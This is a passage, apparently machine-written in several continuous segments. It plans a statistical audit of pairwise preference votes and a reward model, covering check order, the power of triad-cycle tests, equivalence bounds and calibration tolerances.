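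| 7 | Calibration of the reward model on held-out pairs | 41,000 | Score gaps wrong by 2 or 3 percent |
| 8 | Residuals by length, format, topic and rater group | 41,000 | An error of 0.7 points in how often longer answers win |

These figures assume independent votes. The real audit is less sensitive when raters vote many times, and the developer should resample or shuffle whole raters when calculating p-values.

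The checks for position and repeat agreement come first because problems with either can make every later test fail. The group check comes before the triad check because pooling raters can break the loop condition even if Bradley-Terry holds for each person. The last two checks need a trained network, so they can't be run until the main collection.

For the sixth check, 10 raters judge each of 100 triads twice, which gives 1,000 chances for a rater to repeat a cycle. If raters have consistent rankings and err on 10 percent of votes, about 7 repeated cycles will occur by chance. True cycles in a tenth of cases would raise that count to about 59. If raters guess at random, about 31 repeated cycles will occur. A count of 25 would therefore be ambiguous unless the repeated judgments showed that raters seldom guessed.

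The fourth check can also serve as an equivalence test. If Bradley-Terry held exactly, the audit would have roughly a three in four chance of showing that the typical error on these triads was below 4 points. That bound might be tight enough for a developer who trains with β near 1. With β = 0.1, an error of 4 points could change the trained model's odds more than fivefold, so the developer would need more triads or weaker optimization.

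The seventh check, by contrast, will probably reject any reward model because it uses 41,000 votes, so the developer should decide beforehand which errors are acceptable, for example score gaps within 10 percent of the right size. If all the gaps are too large by the same factor, rescaling them is enough. If the errors are concentrated in one topic or group of raters, the developer should collect the next votes from that topic or group.
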